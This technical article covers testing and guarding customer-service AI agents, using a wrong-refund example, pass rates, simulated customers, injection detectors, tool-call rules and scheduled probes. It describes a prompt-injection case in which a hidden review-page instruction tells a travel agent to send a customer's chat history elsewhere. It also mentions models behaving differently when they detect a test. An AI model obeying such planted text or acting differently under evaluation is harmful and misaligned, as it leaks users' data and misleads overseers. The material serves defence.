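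A team that runs each test case several times has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a case passes in three of five runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page lists methods that would score it as 0.6 (the average), a pass (the most common result), a pass (the best result) or a fail (at least five passes required). Using the most common or the best result would hide the two failures.

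### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at the same task. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a team has run a task *n* times and *c* runs passed, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task that passed in 6 of 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or about 97 percent, and pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17 percent.

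The same agent can score high on pass@k, which requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, and low on pass^k, which requires all of them to succeed. pass@k is appropriate when something can pick out the successful attempt, as when a coding agent writes three versions of a program and automatic tests show which one works. pass^k is the relevant measure for customer service, where an agent issuing a refund moves the money on its first attempt. Inspect has a setting that lets an agent try again after a wrong submission. This makes sense for a puzzle, but it would overstate how well a customer service agent serves customers who get only one decision.

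Pass^k differs from the chance of getting through a session of *k* different requests. Suppose two agents each have an average pass rate of 94 percent on 100 tasks. One has a 94 percent chance of passing each task, while the other always passes the same 94 tasks and always fails the other 6.

| | Passes every task 94% of the time | Always passes 94 tasks, always fails 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 94% | 94% |
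| pass^10: one task ten times, averaged over tasks | 54% | 94% |
| Ten requests drawn at random, all handled correctly | 54% | 54% |

The 54 percent figure is calculated as 0.94¹⁰, on the assumption that failures within a session are independent. If failures cluster, for instance because one customer's unusual account causes trouble with everything she asks, more sessions have no errors. At the extreme, if every failure falls in the same 6 percent of sessions, the other 94 percent have none.

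The pass^10 row helps a developer decide how to repair each agent. The second agent is perfectly consistent, so a developer can fix it by studying the six tasks it fails. The first agent's failures aren't tied to particular tasks, so it may need a check outside the model that stops occasional mistakes wherever they occur.

### How much a pass rate can tell

Chance also affects the pass rate itself. If an agent passes 9 of 10 cases, the standard formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of 71 to 109 percent, which is impossible. For pass-or-fail results, the UK AI Security Institute recommends the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100 percent:

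[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If 9 of 10 cases pass, the interval is about 60 to 98 percent. If 27 of 30 pass, which is the same rate, the interval is about 74 to 97 percent. Even the larger test can't distinguish an agent that fails one request in four from one that fails one in thirty.

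These intervals assume that the results are independent. If the 30 results come from running 10 cases three times each, and all three failures belong to one case, the shop has learned little more than that its agent passes 9 of 10 cases. The wider interval is then closer to the truth. Inspect can account for this by treating the runs of one case as a cluster. The intervals also assume that the cases are a random sample of the requests the team cares about, which is false if a developer made up the cases.

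The same uncertainty affects whether an agent meets the release threshold. With 100 independent cases and a threshold of 95 percent, an agent with a true pass rate of 93 percent meets the threshold about 29 percent of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 97 percent misses it about 8 percent of the time. If the developer reruns a failed suite, for up to three runs in total, the weaker agent's chance of passing rises to about 64 percent.

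If every case must pass, even a reliable agent can often fail the suite. An agent that passes each of 100 cases 99 percent of the time would pass all 100 in only 37 percent of runs, and developers might soon learn to ignore the failures. A team could keep the strict rule for a few serious cases, such as payments the shop doesn't owe, run those many times, and use a pass rate for the rest.

### Simulated customers and their mistakes

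An agent's replies affect what the customer says next, so a test can't simply replay an old conversation. Luo and Gao, who describe Meta's system for business agents, give the example of a customer's "yes" or "that one", which stops making sense if the new version of the agent asks a different question. Meta therefore has a model play the customer, using information from the original conversation.

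The main rule is that the simulated customer must raise every request the original customer made and add none. The system first extracts the original customer's requests and answers. The model playing the customer then presents the requests one at a time, and answers a question only if the extracted information contains the answer. It keeps the original wording where that still fits. It has access only to the messages a customer would receive, not to the agent's instructions, searches or reasoning. Where Meta has removed personal data from the original conversation, the system invents values so that the simulated customer can still pass an identity check.

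Luo and Gao test the simulated customer separately from the agent, on four points:

- It expresses all the original requests and no new ones.
- Its questions, answers and tone fit the person it plays.
- Its messages are understandable and reveal none of its own instructions.
- Repeated runs against an unchanged agent give roughly the same results.

People's preference for natural-sounding conversations is only a supplementary measure, because a simulated customer can sound natural and still leave out the refund request or volunteer a delivery date the real customer never mentioned. Either mistake would make the agent look worse or better than it is.

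Simulated customers make mistakes often enough to affect test results. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40 percent of retail conversations from τ-bench, and critical errors in 12 percent. If every critical error made the agent fail, a perfect agent would score 88 percent and miss a 95 percent threshold. In their own telephone tasks, the rates were 16 and 6 percent. They attribute the lower rates to giving tools to the simulated customer, because a model that can check a simulated phone has less to make up.

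A simulated customer who follows instructions perfectly may still behave differently from real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. They concluded that simulated customers were unreliable substitutes for people. Luo and Gao, whose evidence comes from internal tests and samples of Meta's traffic, also don't claim that simulated customers are equivalent to real ones.

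Simulation is still useful for requests that are rare or missing in past conversations. Luo and Gao give spam, break-in attempts, unclear wishes, unusual spelling and anxious customers as examples. Promptfoo generates the simulated customer's messages on its own hosted models by default, so if a shop builds such tests from real conversations, whatever it writes in the instructions leaves its systems unless it turns off hosted generation.

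### Test inputs and live inputs

A suite can have sound graders, enough repetitions and believable customers and still pass the agent that paid the wrong refund. The shop would put its current policy in the test fixture, so the agent would find the 30-day limit and refuse the refund every time. The test result would be correct, because neither the model nor the harness is at fault. The fault is in the live search index, which still contains the old page with the 60-day limit and which the suite does not use.

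Adding a page to the documents that an agent searches does not necessarily start the test suite. Promptfoo's sample configuration for the code-hosting service GitHub runs the tests only when someone proposes a change to the prompts or the test configuration.

A team can gradually make its test suite more like production traffic by adding cases from it, such as complaints, failed conversations and requests the team didn't foresee. Someone still has to determine the right outcome of each case instead of copying the agent's past decision. A fixed set of tests also becomes outdated as customers' requests change.

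The best evidence that offline tests predict live results comes from Nubank. Gupta and colleagues tried successive versions of their card-delivery agent on real customers, starting with 1 percent of traffic. They compared each version's offline failure rate with its score on a survey that asks customers, right after the contact, how likely they are to recommend the service. The two versions with the largest offline gains cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the survey score by 37 points. A version with almost no offline improvement had almost no effect on the score.

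This result is encouraging, but it covers only about ten versions of one agent at one company. The team had used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. Later versions also gained new abilities, such as reissuing a card without staff help, which could have improved both measures. Gupta and colleagues say that live data show problems the offline tests may miss, such as low satisfaction in one group of customers or more transfers to staff after a product launch.

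Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to some errors. The customer who received $80 she wasn't owed would probably rate the shop's agent highly, while the customer it correctly refused might not. A suite that predicts satisfaction could therefore be bad at predicting whether the agent follows the refund policy.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to real conversations.

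A test built from a production case can catch the refund error only if its fixture reproduces the conditions as well as the request. Suppose the shop discovers the error and adds the customer's conversation to its suite. If the fixture contains only the current policy, the test passes even on the version that made the mistake. If it also contains the superseded policy, the test fails, and the shop can change the harness to exclude superseded documents and rerun the test to confirm the fix. The test shows how the agent handles conflicting pages, but it can't show whether the live index contains any. To check that before release, the shop would have to run the suite on a copy of the live index, which would be out of date as soon as someone changed a page.

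## Guardrails that check inputs, outputs and actions as they happen

A guardrail runs during live requests, so unlike a test suite, it works with the documents and orders the agent is using at that moment. It can also stop the agent. In the refund case, the shop would keep its $80 if a guardrail blocked the refund after the model requested it and before the payment system moved the money. Whether the guardrail blocks the refund depends on what it compares the request with.

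### Five places for a check

| Place | What the check receives | Typical check | What can happen on a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | Attack or content classifier | The agent refuses |
| Retrieved text | Passages from the document search | Attack classifier | The harness drops the passage |
| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs | List of permitted tools, rule on the arguments, comparison with the customer's request | The harness blocks the call or asks a person |
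| Tool result | Whatever the tool returned | Attack classifier, personal-data detector | The harness drops or masks the result, or stops the task |
| Reply | The draft answer | Content classifier, comparison with documents or rules | The customer gets a corrected answer or a standard refusal |

LlamaFirewall, a guardrail framework that Meta uses and has released as open source, runs different checks at different points. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review page. The page contains instructions, hidden by an attacker, that tell the agent to send the customer's chat history to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection.

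1. A small classifier, PromptGuard 2, scans the page. If it detects the attack, the framework drops the page before the model reads it.
2. If the classifier misses the attack, a larger model, running a check called AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's next action with what the customer asked for. Summarising her chat history has nothing to do with planning a trip, so the framework halts the agent.
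3. The agent therefore never sends the request to the outside address.

Other frameworks leave more of the design to the developer. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, for example, lets developers write their own rules to intercept or change a model's inputs and outputs.

Microsoft lists four places where its Foundry platform can apply controls: user input, tool calls, tool responses and outputs. Teams usually configure each place separately, which makes gaps easy to overlook. In one example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent's violence filter covers the user's messages and the final reply but not the tool calls or tool responses, so violent content could pass between the agent and its tools unscanned.

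Retrieved text is also likely to go unchecked. When an agent searches through a tool, the passages arrive as a tool response, but the shop's harness runs the search itself before the first model call, so its developers may have to send the passages to a detector separately. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a guardrail that compares replies with retrieved text. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, text marked as the source for this comparison skips all the other filters, including the one for attacks, unless the developer also marks it as content to guard.

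### Classifiers for attacks and harmful content

An attack classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the guardrail acts if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a fast classifier of this kind, says that existing guardrails commonly overfilter harmless content.

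PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the models that run agents. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19. Chennabasappa and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the larger version caught 97.5 percent of the attacks in Meta's private English test set, and the smaller one caught 88.7 percent.

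Those attacks were typed as prompts. An agent's guardrail also has to scan order records, calendar entries and confirmations from tools, which look quite different. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on such material. Liu first ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without any model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the benchmarks' data and repeated the calls, so any output that changed contained an attack.

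The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's standard threshold, and the last two use a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless outputs.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
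| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

In one false alarm, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message that a password had been updated. A guardrail that dropped this message, or paused to ask a person, would have interrupted a task in which nothing was wrong.

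A good score on one benchmark was a poor guide to scores on the others. PIGuard was the best detector on a third test, BIPIA, where it caught 95.1 percent of attacks. Its published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks Liu used for testing. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of those and 55.8 percent of the rest, so training on an attack's wording didn't help once the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs's developers had trained their detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it led on both agent benchmarks.

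False-alarm rates were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, although both benchmarks are simulations with tidier data than most live systems. The shop can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on just a few hundred of the shop's own tool results. Small format changes may also reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false alarms at its standard threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, while it caught about as many attacks. Even without the field names, it caught only 3.0 percent of attacks at the stricter threshold.

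The measured detection rates are upper bounds, as Liu notes, because an attacker who targets a particular detector can lower them.

Content classifiers look for harmful subjects such as violence, and they may not work as attack detectors. An instruction to forward a file or pay a bill can be an attack without containing anything violent or offensive. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content classifier, on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo's attacks. It flagged 85 percent of the curated violations and wrongly blocked 9 percent of sound cases. On AgentDojo, it caught 54 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 10 percent of sound cases.

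A general-purpose model can also act as the detector. It needs no special training, but its results depend heavily on the test. In *CAITLYN* (2026), such judges caught every attack on AgentDojo without a false alarm, but only 50.0 and 63.2 percent of attacks on two harder benchmarks. Liu's two judges, much smaller models from 2024, caught 55 to 57 percent on AgentDojo at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. So AgentDojo is probably too easy to show differences between the stronger judges.

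### Personal data

Detectors for personal data use patterns to find data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but usually need a trained model to find names and postal addresses. A team can choose a different response for each type of data, for example masking phone numbers and blocking any message that contains a social security number.

Whether a guardrail should mask personal data depends on where the data appears. If the shop's guardrail masked the customer's email address in her message, the agent might be unable to find her order. Masking the same address in a reply to a different customer would prevent a leak. Patterns can also match the wrong text. For example, a long order number can look like a phone number. If the guardrail masks it, the order lookup fails, and the cause isn't visible to the customer or the model.

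### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 0.1 percent of them hostile. Its detector catches 95 percent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 hostile requests, it blocks 950.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 9,990.

The guardrail blocks 950 hostile requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 9 percent of the requests it blocks are hostile. Precision is this low because harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1.

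The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of the blocked requests to be hostile. Establishing a rate that low takes a large test. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.9 percent of harmless outputs would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a test that size. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 percent of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs.

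Agents make the problem worse because each task produces several texts to scan. The AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test averaged 3.5 tool outputs. If a detector flags 30.1 percent of harmless outputs independently, it stops about

1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 71 percent

of harmless tasks, close to the 69.1 percent that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2.

Running a second check on the flagged requests can reduce false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it also flags about 903 of the 950 hostile requests but only about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 90 percent of the blocked requests are then hostile, and the slower second check has to run on only 10,940 requests instead of a million. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because different models often flag the same text as suspicious.

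CodeShield, the part of LlamaFirewall that scans agent-written code for security flaws, also works in two stages. The first stage takes about 60 milliseconds and settles 90 percent of cases, and the second takes about 300 milliseconds. In a test on hand-labelled code, 96 percent of CodeShield's alarms were correct, and it found 79 percent of the insecure code. These figures can't be compared directly with the 9 percent above, because insecure code is far more common in such a test than hostile requests are in ordinary traffic.

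People can do the second check only if there are few alarms. Reviewing 10,940 requests a day at one minute each would take 182 hours. Reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real one may also start approving requests without reading them.

### What blocking and delay cost

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested their checks on AgentDojo, using stored runs of ten models. They counted a successful attack as prevented if a check flagged the run, and a successfully completed harmless task as lost if a check flagged it.

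| Configuration | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than PromptGuard 2, but it lost about one in ten of the tasks agents would otherwise have completed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of a million requests were attacks, the rates in the table imply that AlignmentCheck would prevent about 147 successful attacks and lose about 46,000 harmless tasks, or roughly 300 tasks for each attack prevented. PromptGuard 2 would prevent about 101 and lose about 7,000 tasks, or roughly 70 for each attack prevented.

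Those ratios come from older models and simulated tasks, so they are only a rough guide. The choice depends on how much harm an attack can do. Losing 300 tasks to prevent one $80 refund would be absurd, but losing them might be reasonable if the attack could expose every customer's records.

Delay is easier to estimate. The refund took 5.0 seconds. Running the larger PromptGuard 2 model on the customer's message, the retrieved passage and the two tool results would add about 0.4 seconds, if each text fits within 512 tokens. AlignmentCheck calls a much larger model at each step. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, two steps took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so checking the refund's two tool calls might add 2.4 seconds. *CAITLYN*'s own detector takes 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection, so using it on the retrieved passage and both tool results would more than double the customer's wait.

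The shop can avoid much of this delay by running slow checks only before writes. Looking up an order does no lasting harm if a check later finds a problem, but a payment has to wait for the check's result. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring a similar approach that runs AlignmentCheck only for high-stakes actions.

Checking replies also conflicts with displaying an answer while the model is still writing it, as many services do. AWS's guardrail that compares replies with sources may mark an answer as irrelevant only after the customer has read all of it. To block such answers, the shop has to hold replies back until the check finishes.

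### Can a guardrail detect a wrong answer?

The claim that guardrails cannot detect wrong answers is true of the security detectors described so far. In the refund case, the customer is honest, the old policy page is the shop's own text, and the agent is allowed to issue refunds, so flagging any of this as an attack would be a false alarm. These detectors do what Rao and colleagues call security monitoring.

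Other guardrails do examine whether an answer or action is right, each by comparing it with something different.

| Check | What it compares | With what | Result in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | The reply | The retrieved text | Passes, because both use the 60-day limit |
| Request check | The proposed tool call | What the customer asked for | Passes, because she asked for a refund |
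| Formalised policy check | Claims in the question and reply | Logical rules made from a policy document | Finds the error if the rules are current and the text includes the order's age |
| Date rule on the payment | The delivery date in the order database | The current limit | Blocks the payment |

AWS's **groundedness check** takes the retrieved text, the customer's question and the reply, and scores the reply separately for agreement with the text and relevance to the question. With a threshold of 0.7, the team can have the guardrail block any reply that scores lower on either measure, or only report the score. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported replies but also blocks more good ones.

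Microsoft says its check uses a model trained for the task to decide whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither.

AWS describes its check as testing whether a reply is "factually accurate based on the source", so the result depends on the source being correct. AWS explains that the source is typically the company's own search results. The shop's guardrail would therefore compare the reply with the same old page that misled the agent.

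The check could still block the reply for an unrelated reason. AWS's default version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference. If the shop supplied only the policy page as the source, the statement that $80 is on its way would count as unsupported, even if the refund were correct. Adding the order record and the payment result to the source would fix this, but it would also make the wrong refund more likely to pass.

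Retrieving both policy pages might not help, because AWS combines all the sources before comparing them with the reply. The combined text could support a reply that used either limit.

Microsoft also offers a preview feature that rewrites unsupported statements to match the source. In the example in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a reply mentions version 2.1 of a product, the source lists 2.2, and the feature corrects the reply. This helps when the source is right, but if the shop's agent had given the correct 30-day limit, the feature could have changed it to 60 to match the source. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft promises better agreement with the source documents, not perfect accuracy.

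**Checks against the user's request.** These guardrails check whether an action matches the user's request before the agent takes it. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an assistant to write an email to a client, and the assistant plans to send it as well. Microsoft's Task Adherence check blocks the sending and prompts the user to review the draft. Microsoft recommends the check for agents that can take consequential actions, such as changing records.

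This check would help the shop if a customer asked how refunds work and the agent immediately issued one. Here, the customer asked for her money back, so the refund fits her request. AlignmentCheck would pass the refund for the same reason. It receives the customer's goal and the agent's reasoning and actions, but not the direct results of tool calls, and its instructions are to treat doubtful actions as aligned.

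Microsoft says Task Adherence also considers the policies that the agent received. That wouldn't catch the refund error, because the agent received the old policy.

### Turning a policy into logic

A formalised policy check has its own source for the rules. In AWS's version, called Automated Reasoning checks, staff upload a policy document, and a language model converts it into variables and logical rules. Staff then review the result and test it with sample questions. For refunds, the rule might be

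refund_allowed → days_since_delivery ≤ 30,

meaning that if the shop allows a refund, the order must have arrived no more than 30 days ago.

When a customer writes in, another model translates her question and the agent's reply into values for these variables. A program then checks by logic whether the values can all be true under the rules. The refund has several possible results, whose meanings come from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*:

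- **INVALID** means that the claims contradict the rules. This should be the result if the text says that the order arrived 40 days ago and that the shop allows the refund.
- **SATISFIABLE** means that the claims are consistent with the rules under some interpretation, but may leave out something relevant. This is the likely result if nobody mentions when the order arrived, because the order could be recent.
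- **TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS** means that the system wasn't confident enough in its translation to give a verdict.

The shop should therefore include the delivery date in the text it sends for checking. Otherwise, the check may have no way to find the contradiction.

A VALID result also has limits, because the policy may be incomplete or out of date. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check might declare the plan valid. If the shop had uploaded its old refund page, the check could produce a logically sound proof that the wrong refund was right.

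AWS, which sells this product, claims up to 99 percent verification accuracy for it. That figure does not measure the accuracy of an agent that uses the check. The logic is exact, but a model can introduce errors when it converts the document into rules or the conversation into values.

The checks return findings without blocking anything, so the shop's software has to handle an INVALID result. They work only in English, need the complete reply and add a delay that grows with the number of variables.

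The agent writes its reply after the payment has gone through, so blocking the reply would leave the customer with $80 and no confirmation. To protect the money, the shop would have to get the model's decision in writing and check it before allowing the payment.

### Rules on tool calls

The simplest rule is a list of tools the agent is allowed or forbidden to use. Lakera, a security vendor, offers such lists and says its guardrail detects a call to a forbidden tool whatever the call contains. It suggests testing this with one forbidden and one permitted call. Lists work well for tools the agent never needs. Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access their job requires, since a manipulated or mistaken agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

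A list can't solve the refund problem, because forbidding `issue_refund` would also block the refunds the shop owes. The shop needs a rule that examines the particular payment:

```
def check_refund(call, today):
    order = order_database.get(call.order_id)
    limit = current_policy.refund_days
    age = (today - order.delivered_on).days
    if age > limit:
        return "block", f"order is {age} days old, limit is {limit}"
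    if call.amount > order.total:
        return "block", "refund exceeds the order total"
    return "allow", ""
```

For the customer's order, `age` is 40 and `limit` is 30, so the harness blocks the refund call. An order that arrived 20 days ago passes. The second condition would stop a refund of $800 on an $80 order.

The rule works because it gets its information independently of the agent. It reads the delivery date from the order database and the limit from a setting that staff maintain, without using the search index or the model's reasoning. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same answer every time, and it adds almost no delay beyond the database lookup.

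The rule can make errors when its data is wrong or when a case arises that nobody considered. If the shop extends its limit to 45 days but forgets to update the setting, the rule will block valid refunds from day 31 to day 45. A customer who asked on day 29 and waited three days for an answer would also lose her refund, unless the rule used the date of her request. For exceptions such as faulty goods, the shop could add a third result that sends the case to a member of staff.

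The rule also has to cover every tool the agent can use to give customers money or credit. If the agent could issue store credit through another tool, a check on `issue_refund` alone wouldn't apply. Putting the rule inside the payment system would cover every tool that uses that system, including those used by any agent the shop adds later.

When a guardrail blocks a refund, the harness should give the model the reason, so that it can explain to the customer that the order is 40 days old and the limit is 30. Otherwise the model, which still has the 60-day limit in its prompt, may try again or tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

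A rule on payments can't catch a wrong answer about how long a customer has to return something, because the agent can say "60 days" without calling a tool. A groundedness check will pass the answer because it matches the old page. A formalised policy check with the current limit could catch the error before the customer relies on it, provided its rules include a variable for the length of the refund period.

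## Scheduled test requests sent from outside

A synthetic probe is a test request that a monitoring service sends to the live agent on a schedule. It passes through the same search index, model and tools as a customer's message, so it can reveal that a shop's agent is quoting a refund limit from an old page before a customer relies on that limit. A guardrail can catch the wrong limit only after a customer has asked about it, and a test suite may miss it because the suite runs on a prepared copy of the shop's documents.

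### How web operators probe a service

Probing, or sending scheduled test requests from outside, comes from running websites. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering, distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses data from inside a system, from black-box monitoring, which tests the system's behaviour as a user would see it. By these definitions, probing is black-box monitoring and tracing is white-box.

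Google relies heavily on white-box monitoring and adds a small number of probes. A probe can detect a problem that users have right now, but not one that is about to start or failures that retries hide. If the shop's order lookup fails twice and works on the third attempt, the probe gets a good answer, while the trace contains two failed spans. Probes are better than white-box monitoring at catching a server that returns status 200 with the wrong content. According to Google's chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect this.

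A probe has five parts, which appear in order in this invented configuration:

```
every: 5 minutes
from: [Frankfurt, Virginia]
send: "How many days do I have to return something?"
check:
  - status is 200
  - reply arrives within 15 seconds
  - judge: "The reply gives a limit of 30 days."
alert: after 3 failures in a row
```

The scheduler determines when to send a request, and the location is where the request starts from. The assertions are the conditions the reply must meet, and the alert rule determines when to notify someone.

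Google considers more than one or two probes a minute unnecessary for a website that aims for no more than nine hours of downtime a year. Agents are more expensive to probe. The refund conversation cost about two cents in model fees, so running it every five minutes costs about $5.50 a day, and running it every minute costs about $28. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency among the field's open questions.

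### What changes when an agent answers

A probe can check a web page by comparing it with fixed text, but this rarely works for an agent's replies. An agent may also reply with a question, such as "What is your order number?", so the probe needs a script or a simulated customer to continue the conversation.

The agent's tools are a bigger problem because they act on real systems. Suppose the shop's probe asks for a refund on an order that qualifies for one, and the agent pays $80 each time. At 288 probes a day, that comes to $23,040. The shop has several ways to avoid this, and each leaves something untested:

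- **Ask questions only.** The probe asks for the refund limit and no money moves, but the shop doesn't learn whether the agent applies the limit to an order.
- **Use a test account with a fake payment tool.** The agent decides as usual, but the real payment connection stays outside the test.
- **Request only refunds that the agent should refuse.** A correct agent pays nothing. The shop can put its own card on the test account and stop the probe after the first failure, so a mistake costs little. On its own, this probe would also pass an agent that refuses everyone.

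Test accounts also need maintenance. An order that arrived 20 days ago will be past the 30-day limit in 11 days, and the correct answer to the same probe will then change from "pay" to "refuse". A script has to create a new order or reset the delivery date.

Probes also affect the system they test. If the shop has 1,000 real conversations a day, 288 probes make up 22 percent of the total, which distorts its usage figures and any random sample it sends to a judge. An agent with memory might also save notes from the probes. The shop should therefore label the test account so that other jobs can exclude it, but keep the label out of the prompt, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. AgentStatus, which sells such probes, opens its standard test message by identifying the sender as an independent tester of AI agents, which is considerate to the companies it tests but unlike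 the way a customer would start a conversation.

### Which assertions test truth

Suppose the probe asks how many days a customer has to return something, and the agent, working from the old page, answers "60 days".

| Assertion | What it compares the reply with | Does it test truth? | Result when the agent says "60 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | An expected code, usually 200 | No | Passes |
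| Schema | A description of the right format | No | Passes |
| Text match | A word or pattern, such as "30 days" | Only for short, fixed answers | Fails, as it should |
| Known answer with a judge | The right answer, written down by staff | Yes, while that answer is current | Fails, as it should |
| Agreement between rephrased questions | The agent's other answers | Only when the answers conflict | Passes if every answer is 60 |
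| Change over time | The agent's earlier answers | No | Passes if the agent has always said 60 |

Web monitoring tools mostly offer the simpler kinds of check. According to AgentStatus, Datadog's synthetic tests can check the status code, response time, headers, body, or a hash of the body. A hash is a short code computed from the exact text, so it changes whenever the agent rephrases its answer and is nearly useless for testing agents.

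**Text match** can misjudge an answer even when the expected text is a number. A search for "30 days" would reject "thirty days" and accept "You have 60 days, and the money arrives within 30 days."

**A known answer with a judge** handles these cases better, except when the judge makes errors, but somebody has to keep the answer up to date. For example, if the shop extends its limit to 45 days and the agent switches to 45 while the probe's stored answer is still 30, the probe raises false alarms, which staff will soon notice. If the agent also stays at 30, the probe passes a wrong answer without warning anyone. The probe could instead read the limit from the setting that the shop's payment rule uses, but an error in that setting would then affect both the probe and the rule.

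The wording of the question matters too. The agent might retrieve the current page when asked "How many days do I have to return something?" but the old one when asked "Can I get my money back for order A-118?" The shop should send several versions, including one close to what the customer wrote.

**Agreement between rephrased questions** can be checked without knowing the correct answer. This is a form of metamorphic testing, a software testing method from 1998 in which a tester runs related inputs and checks a relationship that any correct program must satisfy. In AgentStatus's example, an agent tells one caller that the refund window is 30 days and another that it is 60, so at least one answer is wrong. A tester can also check that an agent that refuses a refund after 40 days refuses the same refund after 50.

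Different answers to two requests prove an error only if the right answer is the same for both. AgentStatus counts an agent as wrong if it quotes one price in the morning and another in the afternoon, but the shop may have changed the price in between. Two customers may also correctly get different refund limits because one has a premium membership.

This check is best at finding inconsistent errors. Suppose the agent answers "60" with probability *q* and "30" otherwise, independently for each wording. With *k* wordings, the chance of a contradiction is

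1 − *q*^*k* − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With three wordings, the chance that the answers disagree is 75 percent if the agent is wrong half the time, 27 percent if it is wrong a tenth of the time, and zero if it is always wrong. AgentStatus concedes that nobody can catch a stable wrong answer from outside without a source of truth. It also claims that most failures of deployed agents are unstable errors, but gives no count to support this. The refund error could be stable or unstable, depending on whether every wording retrieves the old page.

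Checking for **change over time** requires only a store of past replies. If the agent said "30 days" all last month and says "60 days" today, the shop has good reason to investigate. But if the old page was already in the index when the probes began, "60 days" is the baseline, and the first alert will come when someone removes the page and the agent starts giving the right answer.

### How many probes it takes to notice a decline

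An agent that always answers "60 days" fails its first probe, and the alert rule above notifies the shop within about 15 minutes. Partial declines take much longer to detect because even an agent with a 95 percent pass rate sometimes fails.

To compare two pass rates, *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after, the usual approximation for the number of probes in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

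The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when nothing has changed (the significance level). The 0.84 sets the chance of noticing a real change of this size at 80 percent (the power). For a drop from 95 to 90 percent,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

| Drop in pass rate | Probes needed before, and again after | Time for each period at one every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
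| 95% to 85% | About 140 | Half a day |
| 95% to 90% | About 430 | A day and a half |
| 95% to 92% | About 1,060 | Nearly four days |
| 95% to 94% | About 8,200 | Four weeks |

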